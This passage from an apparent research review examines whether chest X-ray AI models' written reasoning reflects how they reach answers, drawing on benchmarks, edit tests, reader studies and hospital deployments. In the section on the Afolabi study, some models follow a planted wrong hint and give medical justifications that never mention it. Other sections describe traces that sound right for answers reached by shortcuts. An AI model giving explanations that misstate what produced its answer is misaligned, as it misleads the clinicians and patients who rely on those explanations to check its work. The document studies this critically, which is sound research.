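Each invented trace below lacks one property, and each is followed by a "Yes" for the same patient, who has a normal-sized heart.

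| Trace | True? | Supports "Yes"? | Answer depended on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left costophrenic angle is blunted." The model answers "Yes" to every question about effusions. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The right costophrenic angle is blunted." If someone changes "blunted" to "sharp", the model answers "No". | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The heart is of normal size." If someone changes "normal" to "enlarged", the model answers "No". | Yes | No | Yes |

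A radiologist looking at the film would catch the mistakes in the last two traces and find nothing wrong with the one about the left angle. *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiograph* (2026) lists the blunted angle among the signs that radiologists read from named landmarks. This sign appears in so many reports that a model can produce the sentence from its frequency alone and usually be right.

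An answer rests on the evidence described in a trace only if the steps come from the image and the answer comes from the steps. Researchers can test whether the steps come from the image by editing the film so that the blunted left angle looks sharp, then checking whether the trace changes to match. The word-by-word losses that MedFocus adds up could also show which region each step depended on. To test whether the answer comes from the steps, researchers can leave the film alone, change "blunted" to "sharp" in the trace, let the model finish and check whether the answer changes. Either link can fail while the other holds. The models in *CheXthought* that wrote findings without receiving an X-ray could not have based their steps on an image, even if their conclusions followed from those steps.

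### What radiologists' ratings detect

CheXthought compared the written reasoning of its dataset's own readers with that of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, on 300 X-rays, half of them normal. The models received the same X-rays and reasoning template as the readers. Three attending radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without knowing its source.

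| Quality | Example of a low score | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Misses an obvious effusion | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Causal support | Goes from "no effusion" to "suspected effusion" | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factuality | Reports a catheter that is not there | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Spatial localisation | Puts a left-sided opacity on the right | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
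| Overall | | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human traces scored highest on every quality. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower for spatial localisation on abnormal X-rays (3.42 and 2.96) than on normal ones (4.20 and 4.07), where there is little to locate. MedGemma 1.5 scored higher on abnormal X-rays (4.62) than on normal ones (4.03).

Some of the human lead probably comes from the conditions, since readers could correct their transcripts before submitting them and could open the original report partway through. In the whole dataset, 84% of the human traces refer to change over time, which nobody can judge from a single film. Such remarks may also have revealed to the raters which trace was human. The raters also did not always agree, and the share of scores that were identical or one point apart ranged from 45% to 98%.

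Ratings of this kind test whether the statements are true and whether they support the conclusion. They cannot test whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer, because the raters see only the film and the text, which would look the same if it had reached the answer some other way. MedGemma 1.5 came second to the human readers on spatial localisation, but in the team's occlusion test it still reported nearly half of the findings that had been blacked out.

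Traces can also score high for causal support when the answer is wrong. The team had three radiologists rate traces from several smaller models, including the original Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 300 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. This model was right on only 1.3% of the abnormal X-rays, yet its traces averaged 4.29 for causal support and 4.17 for spatial localisation, compared with 3.00 for factuality. This is probably because it rarely reported disease. "The lungs are clear" supports the conclusion "the X-ray is normal" even when the lungs are not clear, and a trace that reports no abnormality cannot put one in the wrong place.

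Traces that radiologists rate well may also be poor training material. GPT-5.2's traces scored 4.14 out of 5 in the blinded comparison, but when the team trained a copy of the Qwen model on them, its accuracy on two outside datasets fell from 40.3% to 25.0%. Training another copy on the human traces raised accuracy to 52.3%.

### Checking the steps against measurements

Many "reasoning" benchmarks do not score the reasoning. ChestAgentBench, released with *MedRAX* (2025), lists explaining the medical rationale among the skills it covers, but its score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Choi and colleagues object that a final answer alone does not distinguish a model that misses the abnormality from one that detects it but draws the wrong conclusion.

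*CXReasonBench* (2025) breaks a diagnosis into steps that software can check. It has 18,988 questions on 1,200 cases from MIMIC-CXR, covering 12 diagnostic tasks. A program called CheXStruct produces the reference answers by outlining the organs, finding landmarks on the outlines, taking measurements, computing an index and applying a clinical threshold. For an enlarged heart, the landmarks are the outermost edges of the heart and the inner edges of the ribcage, and the index is the ratio of the heart's width to the ribcage's.

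Suppose the heart on a PA film is 420 pixels wide and the chest is 800. The ratio is 0.53, which is above the 0.50 limit, so the heart is enlarged. A model that measures the heart at 500 pixels gets a ratio of 0.63 and also concludes that the heart is enlarged. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would count this as correct, but a similar error on a 380-pixel heart would lead the model to diagnose an enlarged heart in a healthy patient. Checking the model's heart width would catch the error in both patients.

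CheXStruct can check only what follows from the shape and position of organs. It cannot detect opacities or air-fluid levels, so it could not confirm that the base of the invented patient's left lung is white. It produces its references by applying rules to predicted outlines, so they also depend on the accuracy of those outlines. *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiograph* reports that, on real X-rays, models that predicted landmarks directly were more accurate than such rules.

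Lee, Yoon and Choi (2026), in *CXReasonAgent*, go further by having CheXStruct's tools, rather than the language model, do the measuring. The language model never receives the X-ray. It selects which tools to call based on the user's question, then writes a reply from the measurement, criterion and conclusion that each tool returns. If the user asks for visual evidence, the system draws the measurement lines on the X-ray.

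To test it, they built CXReasonDial, 1,946 conversations about 504 X-rays, averaging about 11 turns each. In a typical conversation, the user asks whether the heart is enlarged, then for the ratio, then for the lines on the image. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the conversations from CheXStruct's output and also judged the replies. In the table, a reply "matches" if it agrees with the CheXStruct evidence for that turn. The bottom three models received the X-ray but no tools.

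| System | Replies that match | Replies that match when earlier turns are corrected | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXReasonAgent with Gemini-3-Flash | 99.7% | 99.7% | 73.4% |
| CXReasonAgent with Qwen3-4B | 94.7% | 96.3% | 31.6% |
| Pixtral-Large | 57.9% | 79.8% | 5.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.9% | 76.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.1% | 81.1% | 8.6% |

Lee, Yoon and Choi call the matching score "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with a reference, not whether the reply reports what the model's answer depended on. The agent calls the same program that produced the reference, so its 99.7% score shows that a language model can pass on a number correctly but doesn't show whether the number is right for the patient. The benchmark is deliberately designed this way, to test whether the agent picks the right evidence and communicates it accurately. A separate manual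 review supports the measurements, judging the extraction reliable in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

Gemini-3-Flash's score nearly doubled when it was given the correct answers to earlier turns in the conversation, which suggests that it was taking evidence from the text of the conversation. In one published example, CXReasonAgent and Gemini-3-Flash both correctly concluded that the patient had breathed in adequately, but the rib count is doubtful because CXReasonAgent counted nine ribs and Gemini-3-Flash counted ten.

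Using the same model as writer, test subject and judge is a weakness. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge 100 conversations for each of three versions of the agent. It ranked the versions in the same order as the original judge but gave the one built on Qwen3-8B lower scores.

The agent's design is better evidence of what produced its answer than its scores are. A fixed rule turns the measured ratio into the conclusion, so the written steps describe the calculation that took place. Reading a vision-language model's trace cannot establish this. The design also limits the agent to 12 tasks and adds a new way to fail. If the software outlines the heart badly, the agent will explain the wrong ratio clearly and give no warning, and Lee and colleagues have not shown that it can detect such errors.

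Other step-level benchmarks have a weaker reference. *Step-CoT* (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek, to write answers and explanations for a chain of seven questions about each X-ray from the radiologist's report, so the reasoning between the steps is DeepSeek's reconstruction. *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge only whether each step follows from the one before, so a chain of false statements could get full marks if they followed from one another.

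### Scoring each statement against the image

A more general method, from *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025), needs no reference answers. A second vision-language model, the judge, first writes its own description of the image, then labels each sentence of the trace as perception (a statement about what is in the image) or reasoning (an inference from earlier statements). It marks each perception sentence as true or false of the image, and the score is the share that are false. In the invented trace, "The base of the left lung is white" and "The left costophrenic angle is blunted" are perception, and the sentence about fluid is reasoning. Both perception sentences are true, so the score would be 0 out of 2.

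The study used general images, none of them medical. On 300 examples, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed closely with two human annotators about which sentences counted as perception (correlation 0.93) and less closely about which were false (0.69).

Mostly true reasoning did not reliably lead to a right answer. On MMVP, a test of fine visual details, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model made false statements in only 8.4% of its perception sentences but answered just 35.0% of the questions correctly. Uppaal and colleagues then had another model flag each false sentence so that the original model could rewrite it before continuing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the flagging model, false statements fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, false statements fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Correcting false sentences did not reliably improve accuracy, as one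 would expect if the answers depended little on those sentences.

On chest X-rays, the method would work only if the judge read them better than the model under test. The radiologists in CheXthought gave Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest factuality score of the three models, so a general model of that generation would be a risky judge. Later models may be better, but their judgements would first need to be compared with radiologists'.

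### Boxes as part of the reasoning

Some researchers train models to begin a trace with a box, hoping that the reasoning will then be based on that region. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on brain scans. Its dataset has about 12,000 MRI slices from 64 people with no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. Three doctors boxed the relevant regions, described what they saw, graded it on standard scales and gave the diagnosis. The models learned to produce the same four steps in that order.

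Training on all four steps raised the accuracy of one medical model, ExGra-Med, from 49.4% to 60.4%. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers gave the model the doctors' versions of the early steps and let it complete the rest. The doctors' boxes alone raised accuracy by about 2 points, while their boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%.

The diagnosis therefore followed the description closely, and a correct box did little to make the description correct. The 99% figure partly reflects wording, though, because a description such as "no atrophy" nearly gives the diagnosis, and a model that receives it hardly needs the scan. The test set is also small, since its 1,542 slices come from only nine people.

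The comparison with synthetic traces supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 wrote boxes and explanations for the same slices after receiving the correct diagnosis, so its explanations justified a known answer. Models trained on these traces drew nearly useless boxes, with a mean IoU of about 4%, compared with about 25% for models trained on the doctors' traces. Their diagnoses were only 4 to 5 points less accurate, whereas training on the doctors' traces had raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over training on diagnoses alone. The models therefore got at least half of that gain without drawing good boxes. Chen, Shi and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on shuffled boxes.

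Drawing the true region on the scan had more influence than giving its coordinates in the text. The model diagnosed 73% of slices correctly with the drawn box and 62% with the coordinates. Le-Duc and colleagues suggest that the model made little use of the coordinates. The same might be true of coordinates in a chest X-ray trace, but this experiment cannot show whether it is.

### Changing the trace and keeping the image

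Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the link from steps to answer directly in two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (4 billion). The questions came from VQA-RAD, a collection that mixes chest X-rays with head and abdominal scans. The test has four stages:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answers a yes-or-no question.
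2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and works out which answer the new version implies.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the implied answer differs from the model's own.
4. The model receives the image, the question and the edited reasoning, and answers again.

The model counts as following the edit only if its answer changes to the one the edit implies. The researchers gave the model the same edited text in several ways. In one, they placed it where the model's own reasoning would be, so the model only had to write the answer.

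| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med followed it | MedGemma followed it |
|---|---|---|
| As its own preceding words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "Evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Labelled "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

As a control, the researchers reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical fact. In the preceding-words condition, this changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. So the answers depended on the content of the reasoning, and for most questions the models used the text just before the answer.

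The results do not establish that the original reasoning produced the original answer. An edit from "there is an effusion" to "there is no effusion" nearly states the new answer, and the models followed such edits most often (86.0% and 74.3%). LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words and sometimes just restated the conclusion. A model that would have answered "Yes" without any reasoning might still switch to "No" when given the text "no effusion". A stricter test would edit a supporting detail, such as the angle, and leave the conclusion out of the trace.

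When the edited reasoning was presented as "Evidence", edits to the side of the body had the least effect of any kind of edit. LLaVA-Med followed 3.4% of them and MedGemma 26.3%. When it was presented as the model's own preceding words, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2%, again its lowest rate, while MedGemma followed 47.4%, more than for edits to density or location. These figures come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. A trace that puts an effusion on the wrong side may therefore come with an answer that ignores the side.

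A model that follows the text may also be ignoring the image. LLaVA-Med followed its edited reasoning more often than MedGemma did, but in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, a LLaVA-Med model of the same size answered "Yes" whichever X-ray it received. MedGemma seems to have used both the text and the image. When the researchers presented the edit as evidence and replaced the scan with a plain grey picture, the share of answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so the real image had kept some answers from changing.

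Researchers usually can't write part of a commercial model's response for it, so Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, changed the question instead. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 text-only medical exam questions, giving up to five reasoning steps for each, and every step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

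That figure probably understates how much the models relied on what they cited. Exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who lost one would often still get the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong, but they calculated the correction rate on only the 8 to 14 questions that each model had got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

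Their other test gives stronger evidence. They added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it, and gave medical reasons for answers that had come from the hint.

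### Auditing an answer by its trace

Supporters of written reasoning argue that it lets a clinician audit the answer. Bhowal and colleagues argue this for models that follow their own reasoning, because the trace then shows what produced the answer. A simpler argument applies even when the reasoning did not produce the answer. If a trace puts an opacity on the wrong side or describes a catheter that is not there, a radiologist can see the error and has a reason to distrust the answer that a bare "Yes" would not provide.

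However, a fluent explanation may make readers more confident in an answer that the stated reasoning did not produce. Afolabi and colleagues warn that a persuasive rationale can mislead a patient into accepting a wrong answer, and their small study gives some support for this concern. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' replies to questions from an online medical forum. The physicians distinguished between the models on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three favourably.

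These positions disagree mainly about how often reading the trace reveals a bad answer. If the model writes whatever usually goes with its answer, a wrong answer may come with a false description that a radiologist can check, but a right answer reached through a shortcut will come with a true description. For the patient with the pneumothorax and the chest drain, a model that answered from the drain might describe a thin line at the edge of the lung with no vessel markings beyond it, and the radiologist would find this on the film. For a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain, the same model might give an equally orderly description of a normal chest.

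A false step in the trace is therefore a good reason to doubt the answer, but a flawless trace is a much weaker reason to trust it. Radiologists get the most from a trace by checking its statements against the film before accepting the conclusion, and by reading the rest of the film as they would without it.

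## Evidence from radiologists, new hospitals and clinical use

A model could handle the invented patient with the left effusion perfectly, changing its answer when someone covers the fluid and giving reasoning that matches the film in every sentence. A hospital that wants to use the model would still need to know how it performs on images from the hospital's own scanners, on children and on rare diseases, whether it flags doubtful cases, and what doctors do with its output. Most of the image tests described so far used X-rays from a few public collections, and they cannot show any of this.

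### Other hospitals and other patients

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on six public collections from the United States, Spain, Vietnam and other countries, and on three private ones from four hospitals in China. Five of the models learned by matching X-rays with text, and three are older image classifiers. All eight score each finding and write no text, so their results are indirect evidence about models that do, such as CheXagent.

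The table gives the mean AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a patient with the finding scores higher than one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). PsPG is missing because the paper gives two different public scores for it.

| Model | Learned from | Public collections (findings tested) | Private Chinese collections (4 findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | Images and text | 0.82 (24) | 0.95 |
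| MedKLIP | Images and text | 0.81 (24) | 0.94 |
| ResNet | Labelled images | 0.78 (17) | 0.91 |
| DenseNet | Labelled images | 0.82 (17) | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | Images and text | 0.65 (37) | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | Images and text | 0.66 (37) | 0.72 |
| X-Raydar | Labelled images | 0.49 (16) | 0.36 |

The public column is only partly external because the developers of MAVL, ResNet and DenseNet trained them on some of the same collections, including PadChest, and Xu and colleagues tested on all of PadChest. The private column is the cleaner test because none of the developers had those images.

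The private test covers only pneumothorax, pneumonia, effusion and fracture, and most of the comparison patients were healthy, so the higher private scores don't mean that the models work better in China. In the set used for pneumothorax and fracture, 916 of the 1,074 X-rays were normal. Distinguishing a pneumothorax from a normal chest is easier than distinguishing it from the mixture of diseases, tubes and old scars seen on a hospital ward.

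X-Raydar's 0.36 means it tended to score patients without the finding above patients who had it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its narrow British training data. But a model that simply failed to transfer would probably score near 0.5, so a mistake in preparing its images or matching its labels is also possible.

CheXzero, BioViL-T and PsPG covered all 37 findings in the public test but did little better than guessing on rare or loosely defined ones, such as a flattened diaphragm. MAVL avoids such failures partly because it has a fixed list of 24 findings. A vision-language model that takes free-text questions has no such list, and will usually answer a question about a flattened diaphragm as readily as one about an effusion.

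The clearest drop in performance was in children. Xu and colleagues report that all eight models were trained only on adults. For pneumonia, the models' mean AUROC fell from 0.81 in adults to 0.57 in 371 X-rays of children. (The abstract gives 0.88 for adults, but the reported confidence interval fits 0.81.) MAVL fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and CheXzero from 0.79 to 0.53, while ResNet fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. A hospital therefore can't use the average drop in other models to estimate the drop in a particular one.

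Differences by race are harder to test because the training data can come mostly from patients of one race. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2 that writes reports and compares the X-ray with earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 2.4 million studies from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where 91.5% of the patients were White. They found no worse results for other patients, but warn that those groups were small.

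The Mayo Clinic hid identifying details with black or white boxes on the images, and Sharma and colleagues also note that a model could learn to use these boxes as a shortcut. They think this is unlikely because the hospitals applied the boxes systematically, but they cannot rule it out. They propose removing or masking the boxes and testing again, an intervention test like the one Lotfinia and colleagues ran on disease regions.

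### Predicting where readers will disagree

A model that is wrong about some cases could still be safe to use if it flagged them. Its own confidence is a weak flag, since the systems in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues were often highly confident in wrong answers. *CheXthought* instead trained a model to predict from the image how often radiologists would disagree about a finding, using disagreement rates calculated from the many X-rays in its dataset that several radiologists had read. The model also learned to predict how often three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) disagreed with human readers.

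| Finding | Human–human, observed | Human–human, predicted | AI–human, observed | AI–human, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31.8% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 35.1% |
| No finding | 26.4% | 39.2% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 29.8% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 36.4% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 26.6% | 20.0% | 23.3% |

The overall predicted and observed averages are close, but a program that output 34% for every X-ray would match the observed averages too. Comparing the rates for each finding is a better test, and the model fails it for disagreement between humans. It predicted the most disagreement for normal X-rays, where readers disagreed least. Across all nine findings in the published table, the correlation between predicted and observed rates is about −0.3.

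For disagreement between AI and humans, the same correlation is about 0.9. The model had clearly learned which findings are difficult for AI systems, but it could have done so by learning one typical disagreement rate per finding. The published results don't show whether it can tell difficult effusions from easy ones, which is what a radiologist would need.

The rates are also hard to interpret. Readers disagreed most about pneumothorax in this test, yet across the whole dataset their agreement on pneumothorax was nearly perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. Perhaps the two calculations include different X-rays.

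Agreement among several AI models seems to be a poor reason to trust them. On normal X-rays, the three models disagreed with one another 24.4% of the time but with human readers 44.1% of the time. The models often made the same mistake, so comparing their answers would not have revealed it.

Radiologists' expressions of doubt are not a reliable sign of error either. In CheXthought, 23.0% of the readings were confident but disagreed with the original report, and 22.7% were hedged but agreed with it. In the remaining 54.3%, confident readings agreed with the report and hedged ones disagreed, which is little better than a coin toss. Some of the mismatch must come from the original report, which is only one radiologist's reading.

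### Counting errors in drafted reports

Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X's reports in a reader study that counted errors. Nine radiologists reviewed 600 chest X-ray studies, with three radiologists rating each. Half the X-ray studies matched the usual mix of patients, and the other half all had at least one line or tube, with rare devices and positions over-represented. The radiologists rated the original report and MAIRA-X's report without knowing which was which. An error counted as critical if it could affect the patient's care or required a call to the treating doctor. Missing or invalid ratings reduced the analysis to 561 X-ray studies.

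| Reports with | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Any error that needs correcting | 15.4% | 20.7% |
| At least one missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

The difference in critical errors was statistically significant (p = 0.006) and amounts to about one more report with a critical error in every 60. In an earlier version of the paper, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, the team called the same two rates "comparable".

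Sharma and colleagues also emphasise that 97.4% of MAIRA-X's sentences were free of errors, against 97.7% in the original reports. This measure does not count omissions, because a finding that the draft leaves out has no sentence to check. The table shows that MAIRA-X falls furthest behind the original reports on omissions.

In more than 80% of cases where a reviewer flagged a problem, the other two did not, for both original and MAIRA-X reports. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-reviewed every case that anyone had called critical and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell to 1.2% for the originals and 3.1% for MAIRA-X, but the ratio of the MAIRA-X share to the original share rose from about 1.5 to 2.6.

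MAIRA-X was also weak at recognising misplaced lines and tubes, which made up only 7.7% of the devices in its data. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every device themselves. Their study did not record reading time or test whether radiologists overlook what a draft omits when they know an AI wrote it.

In two other comparisons, readers accepted AI drafts less often than radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The AI reports had more false findings (11.3% against 9.7%) and slightly more missed ones (18.5% against 17.8%). Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, cite a 2025 evaluation with 113 participants and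 117 radiology cases. They report that participants rated 65.4% of drafts by Harrison.Rad 1, the company's earlier model, as clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

Raters judged radiologists' reports acceptable 73%, 80% and 85% of the time in these three studies, so the standard evidently changes with the cases and the raters. An AI model's acceptance rate means little without the rate for human reports from the same study.

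### Drafts in working hospitals

In three prospective studies, researchers timed radiologists in working hospitals as they read X-rays with and without AI. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) covers AI-drafted reports in live use at a 12-hospital system in Chicago. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at three Chinese hospitals. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) covers a study at one hospital in Singapore.

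| | Huang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Sridharan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Model that drafts reports for all radiographs | Janus-Pro-CXR, a 1-billion-parameter chest X-ray model | Detector for ten findings, with report templates |
| Comparison | Same radiologists before and after | 20 junior radiologists, randomised to two groups | Same 8 radiologists, without AI and then with it |
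| X-rays | 11,980 with drafts, 82% of the chest | 296 patients | 1,054 |
| Time per report without AI | 189 seconds (mean) | 148 seconds (mean) | 2 minutes (median) |
| Time per report with AI | 160 seconds (mean) | 121 seconds (mean) | 32 seconds (median) |

The Chicago study has the most realistic setting. A draft appeared in the radiologists' usual reporting software within seconds of the X-ray, as an optional template. They typically changed about a third of the words in a chest draft before signing. A matched group of radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change in speed over the same period, so a department-wide speed-up is unlikely to explain the faster reporting with the model. But the study didn't randomise the X-rays, and radiologists may have opened the template more often for simple cases.

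Other radiologists rated 800 finished reports, half of them written with a draft, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections issued after signing were also about as common with drafts (17 reports) as before (16). But only about one in every 700 reports was corrected, so even a sizeable rise in errors could go undetected.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could identify an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. The system flagged 78 of 97,651 radiographs, and 56 of the 78 had a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. It found 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent flag and led to a call to the treating team. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas the calls came after 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home with a large pneumothorax and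 called them back six hours later. Doctors never saw the flags, so the study can't show how many patients would have been treated sooner. The reference standard was the radiologists' reports, so the figures leave out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

Bai and colleagues randomised radiologists rather than patients. Each X-ray went to one junior radiologist with an AI draft and another without. Five experienced radiologists then rated the reports from 1 to 5. Reports written with AI scored 4.36, against 4.12 for those written without it, and at least three of the five raters preferred the AI-assisted report in 54.3% of cases. Each group had only ten readers, so a few unusually fast or careful ones could account for some of the difference. The study also excluded patients with earlier X-rays and, in its main analysis, those with a lateral view, so its cases required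 less comparison between images than many hospital cases do.

Radiologists given an AI draft diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without one, a difference of about 48 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI gave junior radiologists the confidence to make a definite diagnosis from an uncertain observation. The difference could mean that the unaided readers missed dozens of pneumonias, or that the drafts caused dozens of false alarms and some patients might have received antibiotics they didn't need. The study's reference standard was reports signed by senior radiologists, which are not an independent test for pneumonia.

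The Singapore study reports by far the largest time saving, but its AI was not a vision-language model. The AI showed a heat map and a probability for up to ten kinds of finding, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each one to fill in a template. The radiologists read the same X-rays twice, first without AI and then with it four weeks later. The two sessions also used different timing software. Familiarity with the X-rays and the change of software could both have inflated the saving.

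Sridharan and colleagues counted how radiologists changed the AI's findings but did not assess accuracy. The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the AI had not flagged in 3.1%. The low rate of additions could mean that the detector rarely missed anything, or that radiologists checked what the software marked and did not search the rest of the film. With AI, they spent a median of 12 seconds on an X-ray that the software had classed as normal.

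*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Reading time fell for X-rays that the AI classed as normal and stayed the same for those with findings. Bai and colleagues instead found that AI saved more time on X-rays with three or more findings (32.5 seconds) than it did overall (27.0 seconds). Faster reading of X-rays that the AI classes as normal carries a particular risk, because the radiologist most needs to keep looking when that classification is wrong.

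### How a displayed box affects doctors

A 2024 randomised experiment in *Radiology* tested whether a box on the screen helps doctors check an AI's advice and whether it makes the advice more persuasive. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice that appeared to come from an AI called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations. For each physician, the advice was wrong for two randomly chosen cases and correct for the other six. As an explanation, some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical example X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's.

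| Physicians' accuracy | Advice with a box | Advice with an example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did slightly worse with boxes, but the difference was not significant, and with only two such cases per physician, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. With either explanation, about three in four final diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong. Every physician received advice on every case, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got right without it.

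Physicians also agreed more quickly with advice explained by a bounding box than with advice explained by an example, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification. The physicians didn't seem to notice the effect, as the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were.

A rough calculation from these figures gives an average accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples if the AI is right three times out of four, as it was here. Taking the figures at face value, boxes give higher accuracy as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. This compares two ways of showing the same advice and doesn't establish that either is better than no AI. It also averages over patients, and those for whom the AI is wrong don't benefit from its being right about others.

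Paul Yi, a senior author, said in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right". The experiment used invented advice, its participants were mostly trainee physicians, and each read only eight cases. A real model's boxes may be worse than those the radiologists drew. A badly placed box could alert a doctor to a wrong answer or send the doctor to the wrong part of the film.

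Later research on explanations has produced mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Some explanations reduced clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong, as a good explanation should.

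The format of a written explanation also affects doctors' diagnoses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in radiology. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, reports that step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic accuracy and led doctors to rely on the advice more appropriately. It also reports that lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well from their own work, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning can improve accuracy and reliance even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

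None of these explanations helps with a finding that the AI leaves out, as MAIRA-X did in 12.7% of its reports.

### Regulatory status of the systems

CheXthought reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays as of early 2026. The paper doesn't separate devices that write reports from those that only detect a fixed list of findings, as the software in Singapore does.

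Mall and colleagues state that neither of their own report-writing models, Harrison.Rad 1 and Harrison.Rad 1.5, is cleared for clinical or diagnostic use in any jurisdiction. The company offers them for research only. Its main argument for report-writing models is the shortage of radiologists, which it says detectors alone cannot solve.

Hospitals have nevertheless used AI drafts in studies with real patients. An ethics board approved the Chicago study and waived the requirement for patient consent because it judged that collecting the data posed minimal risk. In the Chinese trial, patients gave written consent, and senior radiologists reviewed and signed every report. Sharma and colleagues plan to deploy MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic and measure its effect on reporting time and accuracy, with radiologists verifying every finding before they sign.
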